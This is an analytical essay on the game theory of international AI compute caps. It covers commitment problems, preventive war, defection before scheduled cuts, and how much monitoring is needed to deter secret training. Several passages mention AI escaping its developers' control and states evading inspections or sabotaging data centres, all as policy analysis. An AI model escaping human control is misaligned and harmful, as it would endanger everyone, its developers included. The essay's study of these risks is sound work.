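The more a conflict would destroy, the larger the shift in power needed to break the deal. If conflict destroys a tenth of the total, a fall of 0.17 in the declining state's chance of winning is enough to break it. If conflict destroys three tenths, the fall has to be 0.52. If it destroys four tenths, the deal holds even if that chance falls to zero. Two governments that shared the MIRI researchers' fear of extinction would therefore find it fairly easy to satisfy each other. The danger is greater between governments that expect a race to do little damage, or that expect to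 survive it with most of what they value.

A shift in power, in this sense, requires one state to gain on the other. Fast progress in AI doesn't necessarily cause one, because if both states' effective compute grows 15-fold in a year, their chances against each other may stay the same. It isn't obvious which state would gain under a compute cap, or whether the cap would speed up or slow down the shift.

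Powell also uses the condition to explain why states strike first. A state that negotiates for another day gives the other side a chance to attack, which is itself a shift in power. If the states are very patient and conflict destroys a fifth of the total, peace fails when striking first rather than second improves a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers, each of whom would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because the gunslinger who is shot can't retaliate later. But Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. He finds that even in July 1914, Europe's leaders didn't think these advantages were so large that one side would attack regardless of what the diplomats agreed.

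### Slow shifts can also break a deal

A fall of 0.32 in one year would be dramatic, but Krainin (2015) shows that relatively slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist, and that the war may come only after a delay.

Extending the calculation above over several years shows how this can happen. If the shift takes *n* years, the rising state can give away the whole pie every year, but it still can't promise to accept less afterwards than its full strength will bring it. If its strength grows in equal steps, a deal fails in the examples below when *M*₂(now) + δⁿ*M*₁(after *n* years) exceeds B. For a total fall from 0.6 to 0.2, the table shows the most the rising state can credibly offer the declining state, as a share of the total value. Fighting at once gives the declining state 0.48.

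| Years over which the fall is spread | Best offer at δ = 0.9 | Best offer at δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.424 | 0.392 |
| 2 | 0.482 | 0.422 |
| 3 | 0.533 | 0.451 |
| 4 | 0.580 | 0.479 |
| 5 | 0.622 | 0.505 |

At δ = 0.9, two steps of 0.2 just save the deal, because the offer is worth 0.482 and fighting is worth 0.48. At δ = 0.95, the same two steps break it, although neither step is large enough by itself to meet Powell's condition, which is sufficient but not necessary for a deal to fail. For this more patient pair, the fall has to be spread over five years for the deal to hold.

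Spreading out the shift helps only because it gives the declining state more good years before the bad ones, and because people value distant years less. A very patient state values distant years almost as much as near ones, so it cares mainly about where it will end up, and over any fixed number of years the speed of the decline hardly matters to it. This is the opposite of repeated dealings, where patience made promises easier to keep. A government that thinks in decades has more reason to protect its reputation, but also more reason to worry about a rival that is slowly pulling ahead.

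The delay is easy to reproduce too. Keep δ at 0.9, and suppose that the declining state's chance of winning stays at 0.6 for three years and then drops to 0.2 in the fourth. The best credible offer it can get is 0.533 in the first year and 0.482 in the second, so it does not yet have a reason to fight. In the third year the offer falls to 0.424 and it fights. Both states may foresee this from the start and still prefer two years of peace, because fighting earlier would also destroy part of the value of those years. A compute agreement's smooth early years are therefore weak evidence that it will survive a shift both sides expect later.

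These offers are also upper limits, because they assume that the rising state hands over everything at stake until the shift is complete. Any government is unlikely to accept this for five years, and it is unclear what it would mean for AI. A smaller shift would be enough to break a compute agreement that offered the declining state less.

All of this treats each state as a single decision-maker. Powell also considers a faction in power that expects a victory to help it stay there. Suppose the faction has a 50% chance of keeping power if it settles and a 90% chance if it fights and wins. Whichever faction is out of power gets a fifth of the state's share. The state has a 60% chance of winning, and conflict destroys a fifth of the total. The best settlement the rival would accept is worth 0.34 to the faction in power, while fighting is worth about 0.355. The faction therefore fights, even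 though settling would be better for the country as a whole. The out-of-power faction could prevent this by promising to share more generously if it took over, but nobody can hold it to that promise either.

### If rivals can see the shift coming

The strongest objection to applying all this to compute is that the models above assume the balance of power changes on its own. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts result from military investments that a government has chosen to make. A rival that sees the investment can threaten to attack before it is finished. If the threat is believable, the government doesn't invest, power doesn't shift and there is no war.

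Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* contrasts Japan and Germany with Iran. Japan and Germany grew quickly compared with the United States in the 1980s, but the change was gradual and neither chose to build a powerful military or nuclear weapons. The United States never saw them as a security threat. Iran's economy is not gaining on America's, yet a decision to build nuclear weapons would transform relations between the two countries.

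We can illustrate the threat with the earlier numbers. Suppose two states split the pie evenly, which is worth 5 to each. The balance of power will stay the same unless state 1 makes an investment, whose cost we ignore here, that raises its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.8 next year. If state 2 sees the investment before the odds change, it will fight, because fighting gives it 4.8 and waiting gives it no more than 3.74. State 1 then gets 3.2 instead of 5, so it is better off not investing.

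If nobody notices, however, state 1 gets half of this year's pie and can secure 6.4 from next year on, which together are worth at least 0.5 + 0.9 × 6.4 = 6.26 today. The investment is therefore worth the risk if the chance of being caught in time is below about 41%.

Debs and Monteiro find that this temptation creates a second danger. A rival that knows a state might invest in secret may attack without conclusive evidence, so a state that has kept every promise could be attacked because it can't prove that it has. In the example, state 2 gets 4.8 by attacking. If it leaves state 1 alone, it gets 5 if state 1 hasn't invested and at most 3.74 if state 1 has. State 2 should therefore attack if it thinks there is more than about a 16% chance that state 1 has invested.

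Their argument depends on a believable threat. A government may be much less willing to bomb a rival's data centre than to speed up its own construction. The threat of matching construction can also deter, because a state gains no advantage from an investment that its rival copies. But if deterrence fails, both states will exceed the cap and the agreement will end, without either having gained on the other.

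Staying ready to respond also costs money each year. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower accepted that the United States could deter a Soviet attack but worried about the cost of doing so indefinitely. If the cost was too high, he wrote, the country might have to consider starting a war at the best available moment. In Powell's model, when the states are very patient, at least one of them prefers conflict if the two together spend a larger share of their resources on deterrence than conflict would destroy. This can happen even without a shift in power. Under a compute cap, the equivalent spending would include idle reserve chips, intelligence work and the staff needed to restart large training runs quickly.

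### Data centres are easier to see than algorithms

How much of the objection survives for AI depends on what rivals can observe, and compute and algorithms are very different in this respect.

A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a site, a lot of electricity, cooling equipment and thousands of specialised chips, and it usually takes many months or years to build. A rival can follow the construction by satellite and has time to respond before the building opens. This is close to the transparent case, in which the threat of a response should be enough to keep the peace. A rival watching from outside can see that the data centre exists and ask about it, but can't see how many chips it holds or what they are computing.

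Small clusters are much less visible. Sixteen H100s, the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring, would fit in a room that no satellite could pick out. Clusters of that size don't threaten the balance of power today, but they would matter more with better algorithms.

Better algorithms leave few outward signs. A small team can develop a new training method on hardware that the agreement allows, and the result may be a few pages of code. Rivals may learn about it from a publication, a released model, an employee who changes jobs or a spy, or not at all. Even when models are public, researchers' estimates of the pace of progress range from 3x to 60x a year. A government trying to judge a rival's unpublished methods would have much less evidence.

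A rival would notice a tenfold increase in data centres and could respond, but it might not notice a secret training method that was ten times as efficient until a new model appeared. By then the rival's position would already be worse.

Several things limit the danger. Methods that spread quickly help both states and needn't change the balance between them. A state also has to run a new method on chips before it gains much from it, and inspectors may be able to see the training run even if they can't tell how good the resulting model will be. And much algorithmic progress comes from many researchers making small improvements, which is more like the gradual economic growth that Debs and Monteiro contrast with military investment. But Krainin's result shows that a gradual lead can still break a deal if it lasts.

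The objection is therefore strong for a visible building programme and much weaker for secret advances in algorithms. It also suggests that two states could make a compute cap less stable by moving their competition from data centres, which they can watch, to research that is hidden from both. How long a state would have to react to a hidden advance depends on monitoring and is hard to estimate. It is harder still to estimate how large an algorithmic lead would lower a rival's chances by 0.32.

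Uncertainty about a rival's goals can have the opposite effect from the uncertainty Debs and Monteiro study, which is about what the rival has built. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that doesn't know whether a rising rival's goals conflict with its own. Limited steps to contain the rival reduce its incentive to fake cooperation, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. The declining state then has no reason to fight, even if the shift in power is large. In this model, preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows that the two sides' goals are incompatible.

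Powell's reading of 1939 fits this. Britain had been unsure of Hitler's aims for years and made a series of concessions. It went to war after Germany's occupation of the rest of Czechoslovakia had made it more confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy. Washington's restrictions on chip sales to China could be a limited step of the kind that *Hedging for Better Bets* describes, if the United States can learn something about Beijing's aims from its response. But the restrictions also hold back China's AI, and Beijing may read them as evidence that the two countries' goals are incompatible.

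## The argument that states will defect before a scheduled cut

Together, time inconsistency and shifting power suggest that a state that has agreed to a falling compute cap will leave before the burdensome cuts are due, and perhaps long before. This argument is more specific than the usual objection to a halt to superintelligence, that every state has a reason to defect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of that objection from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Responding to a public call for a halt in October 2025, the institute pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion.

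The argument about scheduled cuts has five premises:

1. The costly cuts come late in the schedule.
2. The states' relative capabilities shift in the meantime.
3. Nobody can make a state carry out a cut.
4. Leaving pays more just before a cut than after it, because the state still has its chips.
5. Each state can foresee all this, so each has a reason to leave before the other does.

### Late costs and remaining chips

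Whether members' sacrifices come late depends on where the cap starts. If negotiators set it near the size of current training runs and lower it only to offset better algorithms, members give up little in the first year. The MIRI draft sets its limit below the compute already used to train leading models, so members would make a large sacrifice on the first day.

Late cuts may also hurt less than the large multiples in a schedule imply. A cut that exactly offsets better algorithms never takes away AI that a country already uses. Generals and technology companies would still know what they were missing, but a government could probably defend giving up AI that its people have never had more easily than shutting down a service that hospitals depend on.

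The argument applies even without a shift in relative capability, as the announced-cut example showed. Such a shift gives a state a separate reason to leave, which it may act on whether or not a cut is near.

A state's gain from leaving an agreement depends on what the other side does next, even though nobody can force Washington or Beijing to make a cut. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much the first state to defect would raise its chance of winning the race. The smaller the increase, the more stable the agreement. If the rival can restart its own large training runs within days, the first state to leave gains very little.

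The claim about chips holds only for cuts that require states to give up chips. Suppose two states own 900,000 chips each and must destroy two-thirds of them on 1 January. If one leaves the agreement on 31 December and the other destroys its chips on time, the first has three times as many. If it leaves on 2 January, after destroying its share, both have 300,000. But if the cut only lowers the size of the largest legal training run, as in the MIRI draft, a state can leave in January with as many chips as it had in December, so it may as well wait and see what its rival does.

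Better algorithms make the deadline less important even when states destroy chips. If methods improve by 3x a year, 300,000 chips can do by the following January what 900,000 could do before the cut. A state that complies can therefore still build the same AI by leaving the agreement a year later. It gives up the chance to leave with three times its rival's chips, but it had that chance only if the rival was going to cut first.

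### Which state would want to leave

In Fearon's and Powell's models, the declining state acts first because its position will only get worse, whereas the worry about scheduled cuts is that a state will leave because it expects to gain. Comparing what each state expects if the agreement ends with what it expects if the agreement lasts helps explain how these two motives fit together.

A state may gain from the end of the agreement if, for example, it has more chips and better models than its rival and the cap stops it from using them. It will leave once the next cut would harm it more than the agreement benefits it, even if the balance of power never changes. Such a state would stay through the early years, when the cuts do it little harm, and leave just before a much more harmful one.

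A state may instead gain if the agreement lasts. A country that starts behind could use the years under a cap to build chip factories or improve its algorithms while its rival's extra hardware sits idle. This rising state wants to stay in the agreement, but its rival loses ground with every year of compliance. The rival therefore has a reason to leave before the shift in power goes too far, which might be years before any painful cut.

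Both descriptions can apply to the same pair of countries. If a cap shrinks the leading country's advantage, that country is the declining power under the agreement and would gain by ending it. The theory and the worry are then about the same country.

Both states may also expect to gain from a race, though they can't both win it. Suppose a race would destroy a fifth of everything at stake. If each state puts its own chance of winning at 60%, racing is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to each, and both prefer an even split. If each puts its chance at 65%, racing is worth 0.52 to each, and no split can give both that much. This is Fearon's other explanation for war, in which each state knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. Sharing information could save the agreement in this case, but it wouldn't help when a declining state already understands its position.

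### Where the United States and China fit

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, the American broadcaster VOA reported in autumn 2026. Michael Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there. According to most reports he has seen, Chinese experts don't expect to face a profound strategic disadvantage soon. They see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

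These are experts' impressions of what each side believes, not measurements of the gap itself. On this evidence, neither government thinks it is losing. That makes a desperate attack less likely, but it also makes an agreement harder to reach and keep, because both think they can do well without one. The situation seems closest to a mild form of the case where both states expect to gain. Their beliefs don't flatly contradict each other, since the United States could keep the best models while China did better at using AI throughout its economy.

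A cap might change this. The United States has more advanced computing power to leave idle, so a uniform limit on training runs could shrink its lead. It would then benefit if the agreement ended, while China would benefit if it lasted, so the United States would be more likely to leave. But a cap that didn't restrict research might let American companies extend a lead in algorithms, in which case China might be more likely to leave. Nobody can tell which would happen without knowing how good each side's unpublished methods are.

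In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller raises the possibility that China might be content to let the Americans reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, copy what they had done and then make better use of it. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do a wide range of important tasks at least as well as people. A government that plans to copy another's work has little reason to be the first to leave an agreement, since it needs someone to follow.

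### A three-year example

A scheduled cut could cause an agreement to collapse well before the cut is due. In an example with invented numbers, states R and D sign a three-year agreement with a large cut in the third year. R can leave in year 1 or year 3, and D can leave in year 2. Each state receives 8 for each of the first two years if nobody leaves, and 25 for the final year if R makes the cut.

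The value to R of leaving rises from 18 in year 1 to 30 in year 3 because better algorithms make its chips more useful. Leaving in year 2 is worth 17 to D. R receives 6 if D leaves, and D receives 5 if R leaves. Each of these values covers the rest of the three years.

| What happens | R's total | D's total |
|---|---|---|
| R leaves in year 1 | 18 | 5 |
| D leaves in year 2 | 8 + 6 = 14 | 8 + 17 = 25 |
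| R leaves in year 3 | 8 + 8 + 30 = 46 | 8 + 8 + 5 = 21 |
| Nobody leaves | 8 + 8 + 25 = 41 | 8 + 8 + 25 = 41 |

To find out what the states will do, start with the last decision and work backwards:

- In year 3, R compares 30 for leaving with 25 for making the cut, so it would leave.
- In year 2, D foresees this. If it stays, it will get 8 now and 5 when R leaves, which makes 13. It can get 17 by leaving, so it would leave.
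- In year 1, R foresees that D would leave. If R stays, it will get 8 now and 6 next year, which makes 14. It can get 18 by leaving, so it leaves at once.

R ends up with 18 and D with 5, although each would have had 41 if they had kept the agreement. R leaves in year 1 only because it expects D to leave in year 2, not out of impatience or hostility. D would leave only because it expects R to leave in year 3. R is 23 worse off because it had the option of taking 30 instead of 25 in the last year.

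The collapse is also easy to prevent. If R lost 6 by leaving in year 3, for instance by forfeiting a deposit, it would make the cut. D would then stay, because staying would give it 8 + 25 = 33 and leaving would give it 17, so R would stay in year 1.

Even without a penalty, a little doubt about whether R will leave makes the agreement last longer. Suppose D thinks there is a probability *q* that R will prefer to make the cut. Staying in year 2 is then worth 8 + 25*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 13 + 20*q* to D, which is more than 17 if *q* is above 20%. R can then count on D to stay, so R also stays in year 1. If *q* is 30%, both states comply for two years, and there is a 70% chance that R leaves when the cut is due.

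So the agreement collapses early only if it is very nearly true that rivals foresee everything. Defection at the cut seems a much safer prediction, because it only requires R to prefer 30 to 25 when the time comes. If R does wait until the cut to defect, two years of full compliance would give D very little evidence of what R will do in the third.

### An agreement without a last date

The calculation works backwards from a final decision, so it may not apply to a treaty that never expires. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models an agreement of limited length, concedes that repeated renewal could make agreement easier, because states that expect to keep dealing with each other have more to lose. In the example, if a fourth year of the agreement were worth 6 to R, R would stay, because making the cut would be worth 25 + 6 = 31.

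The problem in the example starts with the cut, and a treaty with no end date can still contain a cut that one state would rather avoid. R must also value the later years. If each one brings another, more burdensome cut, R may doubt that the agreement will survive its fourth year, and so value that year at much less than 6.

A treaty with no timetable, like the MIRI draft, makes it harder for states to reason backwards from the decisive cut because nobody knows which meeting will produce it. This may prevent an early collapse, but it doesn't make the cut any more attractive to R when that meeting comes.

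Repeated interaction does not always encourage cooperation, either. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) first models a single round between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most growth but each country does best by sabotaging the other. Adding repeated rounds strengthens the incentive to compete.

### If a race endangers both sides

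The argument that states will defect assumes that a state would benefit from leaving the agreement. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that it wouldn't, based on what people who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually assume, which is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished. If AI powerful enough to defeat any army escaped its developers' control, it would endanger them as much as anyone else. Even if the developers kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could overthrow their own country's democracy.

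They think secrecy wouldn't solve the first problem. Rivals who can steal the research will keep pace and erase the lead, and rivals who can't will have more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate if the other will, and defects only out of fear that it won't, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

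The three-year example changes in the same way if racing is dangerous. Suppose leaving in year 3 carries a risk of a catastrophe in which R would get nothing. R will make the cut if it puts that risk above one in six, since 30 × 5/6 = 25. D then has no reason to leave in year 2, and the agreement holds from the start.

Roussel and colleagues ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be to deter states from racing. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses gives up speed for safety but can still reach superintelligence first. A state that races and gets there first has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. They measure the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1.

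Their formulas give two thresholds for evenly matched states, assuming that the winner takes everything and there is little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence. Both states prefer a joint pause to cheating on it if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Each will pause even while the other races only if losing control is at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between these thresholds, the states are in a trust dilemma. With moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8.

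In an unequal contest, by contrast, a leader with an 88% chance of winning when both states behave alike never gains by breaking a joint pause. The laggard does gain, unless losing control is at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, because the leader's caution gives it a rare chance to overtake. So in this model the laggard is the likely defector, whether or not a cap is helping it catch up. But Roussel and colleagues treat the contest as a single decision, so their model can't show when the laggard would defect.

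The objection is strong if both governments share the fear, but Katzke and Futerman give an example in which fear isn't enough to make a government hold back. Suppose the United States believes that its own superintelligence project has a 10% chance of ending in disaster. It also believes that holding back would leave a 20% chance that China builds superintelligence, an outcome it considers just as bad. It will then go ahead. So shared fear supports the agreement only while each government is fairly confident that the other will comply.

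The fear may also change during a schedule. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to remain rational only while a little more safety is worth more than getting ahead of the rival. Governments will have less reason to make the later cuts if safety research goes well in the first few years of an agreement, and more reason if serious accidents become more common.

Roussel and colleagues think that fear of losing control of AI is growing and that this makes a pause more plausible. Much of their evidence, such as opinion polls and open letters, is Western, so it is of little use for judging Beijing's views. They also cite President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

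### When nobody knows who is rising

A government that can't tell whether it is gaining or losing power has less reason to leave early. Powell's condition depends on the shift in power that a government expects. If it thinks a large shift is equally likely in either direction, it expects no shift on average and has nothing to prevent. Roussel and colleagues also suspect that a pause would be stable in more cases if states were less sure how far ahead or behind they were, although they haven't modelled this.

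Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view in the same collection as Mueller. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which states know little about each other's capabilities and intentions and so miscalculate. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Her argument fits the case in which two governments each put their chances at 65%, because they are also uncertain and each has resolved its doubts in its own favour.

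The uncertainty will not last either. By the time the third cut is due, both governments will have three more years of intelligence reports and new models to judge their position by. A state that finds it has fallen behind may then want to leave, even though it had no reason to at the start.

### Would a state that is falling behind attack?

A dissatisfied state might try to stop its rival by force instead of leaving the agreement and building again. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that great powers won't accept a large disadvantage in AI and will disable projects that threaten them, perhaps by secretly degrading a training run or physically damaging a data centre. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They deny that they are advocating attacks, and argue that neither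 side will bid for dominance if each knows the other could sabotage the attempt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that this deterrence is stable only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing and can sabotage it.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, are more sceptical. They examine three scenarios and conclude that the absolute probability of war is low. They also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A state with a monopoly is ahead only until its rivals catch up, so in Fearon's terms it is a declining state at the height of its power.

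Mazarr doubts that the threat of sabotage is believable. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither has good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. He also expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, so there would be no obvious moment to attack. Each side would watch the other with growing paranoia. He would prefer the two governments to make their own AI programmes harder to destroy and promise not to attack each other's, though he admits that they trust each other too little for promises alone to work.

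Fearon himself argues, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that a lead in AI is worth less than either side of this dispute often assumes, because AGI is unlikely to give a state a reliable way to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons or block them all. An attack would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse, and the rival could use decoys or smuggle bombs across the border. The United States has a far larger economy than North Korea and still can't safely invade it. If he is right, even a large lead in AI shifts power between nuclear-armed states by less than the models of preventive war require.

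But Mueller points out that a government could attack because it feared that its rival was about to escape nuclear deterrence, even if this was technically impossible. He also counts cyberattacks, sabotage and the assassination of researchers as attacks, and some of these are cheap and hard to trace. The sceptics have a good case that open war is unlikely, but a weaker case that covert sabotage is unlikely, since states have often used it against each other's weapons programmes.

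The dispute matters less for a compute cap than it might seem, because a state that fears falling behind can leave the agreement and build. The threat of sabotage may even discourage it from leaving. In the three-year example, suppose D could try to disable R's project after R left, and R would get 6 instead of 30 if D succeeded. R would then make the cut if it thought D had more than about a 21% chance of succeeding. However, a rival that can sabotage a defector can also sabotage a state that complies. If the agreement collapsed into a race, the danger would also extend beyond data centres. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

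A written cap might reduce one of the dangers Mazarr describes. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, distinguishes between threatening a state that has broken a clear rule and striking first because no rule exists. Without an agreement, each government has to guess when its rival's progress has become intolerable. Under a cap, any training run above the limit is a breach, whatever the resulting model can do, but this helps only if the other government finds out about the run in time.

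## How a hidden advance shortens the time to respond

The response window is the time a state has to detect a rival's illegal training run and act before it loses its lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause in AI development between two rival powers and finds that this window shrinks even while both comply. He then asks how long the two powers would keep paying for the inspections that a shorter window requires.

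### Why a paused leader loses time

In Gan's scenario, two countries stop training better models when the leader has AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and the follower is six months behind. While both comply, the gap between them stays the same. If the follower secretly continues training, it needs 12 months to match the leader's frozen models. This is twice its lag because a follower learns much of what it knows from the leader, and has less left to learn from the leader as it gets closer.

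A simplified version with constant research speeds shows how this works. Call the gap 100 points. The follower starts by closing about 17 points a month, of which 13 come from learning from the leader and 3.4 from its own research. When only 50 points remain, learning brings in half as much, and the follower covers the last stretch almost entirely through its own research. The catch-up time is

*T* = ln(1 + *sG*/*a*) / *s*

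where *G* is the gap, *s* is the share of the remaining gap that learning closes each month (here about 13%) and *a* is the follower's own monthly progress.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute. If the follower starts cheating a year into the pause, its research runs twice as fast as it would have at the start, and it catches up in 8.6 months. If it starts after two years, it catches up in 5.7 months. In Powell's models a deal fails because one state grows stronger than the other, but here the visible gap stays the same, so the leader can learn little from it about how much time it has to respond.

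An inspection standard that is adequate in the first month can therefore fail later. Suppose inspectors have a year to find any breach. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and the inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower had already passed the leader's frozen models more than a month before they found the breach.

### The four payoffs

Each country in Gan's game either pauses or advances, and its payoff depends on what the other does.

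| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances and the rival doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

These numbers come from simple assumptions. Each country values survival at 1 and sole strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control, worth 2, unless one side breaks out. The risk of a catastrophe that wipes out everything is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

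Without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and get 1.0 instead of 2.5.

### How much monitoring it takes

Let *m* be the rate at which inspectors would discover a secret programme, in findings per month, and let *w* be the response window in months. If they discover it in time, the other country restarts its own development and both end up in the race. The monitoring needed to deter cheating follows in three steps:

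1. A secret programme escapes discovery for the whole window with probability e^(−*mw*).
2. A cheater gets 3.2 if it escapes and 1.0 if it doesn't. Cheating is worth no more than the 2.5 from complying if the chance of escape is at most (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 68%.
3. Taking logarithms, this means *m* ≥ ξ/*w*, where ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383 measures how tempting a breakout is.

With a 12-month window, *m* must be at least 0.032 to deter cheating. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme and have only a 32% chance of finding it in time. A government would still not gain on average from cheating, because it would lose so much if it failed, but one that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

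Monitoring must also cost each country no more than it gains from cooperating. Cooperation gains each country 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 over racing, and Gan sets each country's monitoring cost at 27*m*, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Deterrence requires an *m* of at least ξ/*w*. With ξ = 0.383, the window *w* must therefore be at least 0.383/(1.5/27) = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

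| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed | Value of cooperating after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when its value falls below the 1.0 that each country gets from racing. Inspectors could still deter a breakout in month 24, but both countries would rather race than accept the inspections needed to deter it.

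Even on the first day, the most monitoring the two governments will pay for gives only a 49% chance of catching a breakout in time. A nervous government would want better odds, and if either government insists on them, there will be no agreement.

Gan's condition shows only that cooperation is possible. Even when it holds, two states that expect each other to race will race, as in the repeated game.

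### What moves the date

The last month in which cooperation can survive varies a good deal with the inputs to Gan's example:

| Change to the example | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never possible |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
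| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Leader expects 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |

The figure of 31.8 is close to the end of the planned 36-month pause. A breakout after that would not succeed before the pause ended.

Shared safety research makes cooperation less risky, which makes the pause more valuable and cheating less tempting. But it doesn't slow the follower down, which would lengthen the window directly. In a separate calculation, Gan finds that cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and that halving the rate at which it learns from the leader raises it to 14.9. By that comparison, keeping methods secret can add at least as much time as restricting chips, though he doesn't model what either would cost.

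Rivals that are nearly equal have much less time to respond. If the follower relies less on learning from the leader and more on its own research, its progress doesn't slow as it closes the gap. When learning supplies 41% of its initial progress instead of 81%, cooperation ends at month 2.5. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind catches up in 4.4 months. In that case, no agreement is possible at the baseline cost of monitoring, though one could start at half that cost.

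If the two rivals are exactly level, a cheater is ahead from the first day, so how long cooperation lasts depends on how large a lead the cheater needs before the other can no longer recover. Gan measures this lead in months of full-speed progress. Cooperation is never possible if a six-month lead is decisive, but it lasts until month 12.4 if the cheater needs a 12-month lead.

The United States and China may be closer to this end of the range than the baseline suggests. In written testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Kyle Chan put China's top models "several months or more" behind America's, which fits a six-month lag. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts a gap of three to six months, although America has about five times the compute. But Gan's baseline assumes that the follower does only as much of its own research as 1.7% of the leader's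 compute would allow. If the follower has a fifth of the leader's compute and learns nothing from the leader, his formula gives a window of about 8.7 months for a six-month lag, and cooperation ends around month 5. For a three-month lag, the window is 5.3 months, which is too short for cooperation even at the start. Any learning from the leader would shorten both windows.

These substitutions are crude because each country's chips are spread over many companies, and a government that wanted to cheat might not be able to gather them. They still suggest that 18.9 months is a high estimate for this pair.

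### Would a state really restart?

All of this assumes that a country that catches its rival cheating will go back to racing. By then it has paid for the inspectors, so it only has to compare racing, worth 1.0, with waiting, worth 0.6. Racing is worth more, so its threat to restart is credible. More generally, restarting has to recover enough strategic control to outweigh the cost of development and the added risk of catastrophe. In Gan's baseline, the recovered control is worth 1.2, and the cost and added risk total 0.8.

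The threat is weaker if racing is very dangerous. The scenario from which Gan takes his rates of progress has much more extreme estimates of risk than his payoffs do. In that scenario, a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, while cooperating through all 36 months carries a 2.3% risk. With an 80% risk, the control that a country could recover by restarting is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, less than the 0.6 it would spend on development. It would therefore rather let the rival go ahead, and because the rival knows this, no amount of monitoring deters it.

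Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. By month 10.4, the window is too short to justify the cost of monitoring. With these risks, cooperation can be supported for only about four months, and the agreement must first last half a year without a credible threat. If AI is less dangerous, so that a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the first day. But there is less to gain from cooperating, so the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 at half the monitoring cost.

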